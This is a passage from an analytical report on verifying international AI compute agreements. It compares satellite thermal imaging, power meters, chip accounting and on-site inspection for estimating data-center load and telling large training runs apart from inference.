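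Real fleets can draw much less than 1 kW per chip. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the power demand of a fleet of 155,410 AI chips over 185 days. Average demand, including cooling, was about 56 MW, or 0.36 kW per chip. Many of those chips are presumably older or smaller than an H100 and so compute less. Estimating a fleet's computation from its power demand or chip count therefore requires knowing the chip models.

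Power is also not proportional to computation, because idle equipment still draws power. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the idle level at 20 to 25 percent of a facility's full power. If idle power is 20 percent, a site at 60 percent of full power is doing about half of its possible work, since (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argued that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use should give a reasonable approximation of its operations, though perhaps only good enough to reveal large violations. An error of a factor of 2 fits that description, but it matters less than it seems to because the proposed limits differ by much more. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, with one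 setting the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷.

The 100 MW site in the example would take eleven months to reach 10²⁷ operations, long enough for satellites to gather dozens of clear images. It would reach 10²⁵ in a little over three days and 10²⁴ in eight hours, probably between two clear images. An operator who spread 10²⁵ operations over the full 90 days would need less than 4 MW. Remote estimates of load could therefore help check compliance with only the highest limits, at best.

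### Power draw in training and in serving users

The main alternative to training is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' queries. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings for both, which researchers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies took ten times a second on servers with four H100s each. A server answering queries drew more power as requests increased, until it reached a maximum of about 2.8 kW, or 80 percent of its 3.52 kW rating, at 25 requests per second. The power drawn by 16 servers training an image generator swung between about 12 and 48 kW, or 21 to 85 percent of their combined rating.

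The researchers then simulated a year at two whole sites, a 10 MW one running a mix of training jobs and a 1 MW one serving users. Even with every server occupied, the training site peaked at about 73 percent of its rated power and the serving site at 80 percent. An analyst who correctly estimated that a site was drawing 75 percent of its rated power might therefore wrongly conclude that it had free servers.

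These figures probably understate what a large training run draws. The training tests used at most 64 chips, and the language-model test fed each chip one example at a time, which does not keep the chip fully busy. In earlier measurements from commercial data centers, summarized by Vercellino and colleagues, training clusters came within about 3 percent of their power limit at peaks, while serving clusters stayed about 21 percent below it. That difference of 18 percentage points is only slightly larger than the error of a 30-day estimate at a power plant, and an analyst would have to know the power limit to use it.

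The daily pattern of power use might be a better clue. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a training run keeps thousands of chips at or near rated power for several days to several months, so from hour to hour it resembles a steady industrial load. Power use from serving models follows users' daily and weekly routines. In the laboratory's simulation, requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., with less work at weekends.

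The daily pattern fades as a serving site gets busier, because no idle servers remain at peak hours to take extra requests. When the simulated sites averaged 80 percent use, the highest load was 1.21 times the average at the serving site and 1.24 times the average at the training site, a difference too small for an outside observer to detect. Load can also stay nearly flat in a fleet that both serves users and runs other jobs. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, the reconstructed load of the 155,410 chips in such a fleet varied by only about 6 percent of the average within a typical day. These results come from a simulation and a reconstruction, and metered records from large commercial sites would be better evidence. If both are roughly right, finding a site equally warm by day and by night would be only weak evidence of training.

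Anyone who follows a site over time can mistake added equipment for busier chips. The same fleet's average load rose by 39 percent between the first and last weeks as the operator added equipment, which would have looked like heavier use to an analyst who kept the original capacity figure.

Training leaves a more distinctive pattern in power use over seconds and minutes. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, and 405 runs of serving. During fine-tuning, power rose and fell with each step of the computation and dropped close to idle whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. Continuous serving also produced regular swings, but power never fell to idle.

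*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how such a rhythm would appear in the readings of a single meter at the edge of a site. It assumes one dominant training run among smaller training jobs, and compares this with the same site when serving replaces the dominant run. The smaller jobs have rhythms in the same frequency range, so they can leave weak traces even when there is no large run.

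Satellites would not detect any of this. Suppose a site's power falls from 100 to 25 MW for ten seconds while the software saves the model. The cooling system receives 750 megajoules less heat. If it contains 1,000 cubic meters of water, the water cools by less than 0.2 °C, and the outdoor equipment by about as much. A change that small would not be visible even in a thermal video of the site, and satellites take single images days apart.

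### Why low load is stronger evidence than high load

Many facilities other than AI data centers draw steady power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, which an analyst could usually rule out from images of the buildings. Bitcoin mines are harder to rule out because they are also halls full of computers with rows of fans outside. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, totaling an estimated 10,275 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. Even a perfect record of steady full load would fit a Bitcoin mine, a data center busy serving AI models to users, and a training run equally well.

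The same measurements can be much more informative when the load is low. Computation requires energy, so a site that drew little power for three months cannot have done a large training run in that time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of sites in the middle of a large training run would appear to be near full load, and so would 60 percent of large computing sites doing anything else. An analyst who starts out thinking that training is as likely as not should raise the probability to only 61 percent after observing a high load, but cut it to 11 percent after observing a low load.

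A low load also limits how many operations a site could have performed. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations at one site in 90 days, but the evidence shows that the site drew no more than 40 MW on average. Even under assumptions that favor the developer, with chips 1.6 times as efficient as in the earlier example and a realized efficiency of 50 percent, the site could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the claim. Epoch AI used the same reasoning when it counted the chillers at Colossus 2 and contradicted the claim of a gigawatt cluster, but it relied on installed cooling instead of measured load.

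A remote estimate can cast doubt on a claim about load only if the gap between the two is large. Software trained on ordinary sites tends to underestimate the load at busy ones, so an estimate of 70 percent would not contradict a claim of full load. An operator could also hide heat or imitate it.

A low load does not rule out a training run that is small compared with the site, or one spread over several sites. A 1,000 MW campus could devote 100 MW to training and leave the rest idle. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw only about 6 MW. They think a government determined to break an agreement could accept this arrangement even if it cost 30 percent more.

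### What verification researchers expect of satellites

Researchers who study how countries could check an AI agreement mostly want to use satellites to find data centers, not to measure how hard known ones are running. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden computing capacity. The list of methods for verifying what known chips are doing includes on-site inspectors, cameras, and devices on or near the chips, but not satellites.

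In an early and optimistic assessment, Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because the chips produce a great deal of heat that is difficult to mask. They base this on the amount of heat, not on measurements from above. Most of that heat leaves in moving air, so the signal is weaker than one would expect from the number of megawatts. An infrared image might still reveal a large cooling yard where nobody expected one.

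Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, mainly because a cluster can be too small to stand out. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which hundreds of existing data centers could supply. Cooling equipment might reveal some clusters, but they expect that a government could disguise the difference. They add that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly find ones that aren't used for AI. They would rather track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, and monitor data center construction as a useful addition.

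Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW and doubtful below it, partly because equipment changes with size. At 10 MW, they expect large cooling towers or chiller plants next to a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers, which serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters but only 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket.

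They also rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer of software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which it starts to miss data centers, and the test does not show how often it would mistake another building for one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

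Koopmanschap and Barten would agree with Scher and Thiergart that satellites might miss a 6 MW cluster, because it is below the 10 MW limit. Their remaining disagreement is about what a violator would do. Satellites are useful if a large training run needs one large site, and much less useful if the run can be split across 20 small ones.

Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and considered only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They mention satellite images only as one of the "less robust" supplements.

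The Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes, from its own image analysis, that visible-light images are better suited to monitoring construction than continuing operation. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, it reports that estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. It leaves thermal infrared to future research and recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with an agreement.

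### Power meters and on-site inspection

A meter on a site's power supply would remove most of the guesswork about load. It records every hour, in any weather, and its error is small compared with the 15 percent or more in satellite estimates. A meter that takes several readings a second could also detect the rhythm of training, which no satellite can. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a government were trying to defeat the method. Temporary access to the code would make it easier, because inspectors could then record the power use of known jobs.

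A meter still does not reveal which chips use the power or how efficiently. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and identify the models. The errors in the earlier table give a rough idea of what each kind of evidence is worth to someone estimating the operations in a 90-day run:

| Evidence | Remaining error in operations |
|---|---|
| Satellite images only | A factor of 2.0 |
| Power meter only | A factor of 1.8 |
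| Satellite images, with the chip model known | A factor of 1.7 |
| Power meter and a count of the chips by model | A factor of 1.4 |

Knowing the chip model improves the estimate slightly more than a perfect meter would. This depends on the assumed ranges, but it suggests that purchase records or customs data could improve a remote estimate more than another satellite would. The uncertainty remaining in the last row is about realized efficiency. Reducing it would require records of the training run or a rerun of part of it on computers that both sides trust.

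Baker and colleagues describe a procedure called compute accounting that combines these pieces. Sensors measure how much work a site's chips have done in total. The operator declares every large job, and the other side re-runs parts of some of them to check that the declarations are accurate. If the declared jobs add up to the measured total, no work is left over that could be a hidden training run. Most of the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers that this requires do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the method until much more research is done.

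On-site inspection needs less new technology. Wasil and colleagues point to the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year, and to the rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which let a country call for an inspection at short notice. For AI, inspectors could check serial numbers, logs and training records. But the host government has to let them in, which is why Zhang proposed using satellites to monitor enrichment plants.

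### Checking a declared load

Satellites can observe a site without the host's permission, which makes them most useful for checking what the host has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses them to assess governments' reports and plan its visits.

If an agreement required each large data center to report its hourly load, an analyst could compare each image with the load reported for the time the satellite passed, instead of estimating a monthly average from a few snapshots. Cloudy days would reduce the number of comparisons without biasing the result. If a site reported 40 percent load while running at 95 percent, nine images with the errors found at power plants would give an average about 3.7 standard errors above the reported figure. If it reported 80 percent, the gap would be only one standard error, too small for the analyst to dispute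 the report with any confidence.

An analyst could also use a report of hourly loads to calibrate the images, by fitting the warmth of the cooling equipment to the reported load. This would expose some false reports, such as one that showed low load in a week when the equipment was as warm as usual. It would miss a report that understated every hour by the same proportion, because the fit would be just as good. To catch that, inspectors would have to read the meter themselves for at least one period.

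The easiest declaration to check is that a site is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that when inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, the operator powers them down and inspectors keep confirming that they stay off. Thermal satellites could help, since it is easier to detect whether a site is running than how hard. One warm image of a site declared off, taken on a cold night, would be reason enough to ask for an inspection. A warm image would not show what the chips were doing, and a cold one would be evidence only for the hour when the satellite passed.
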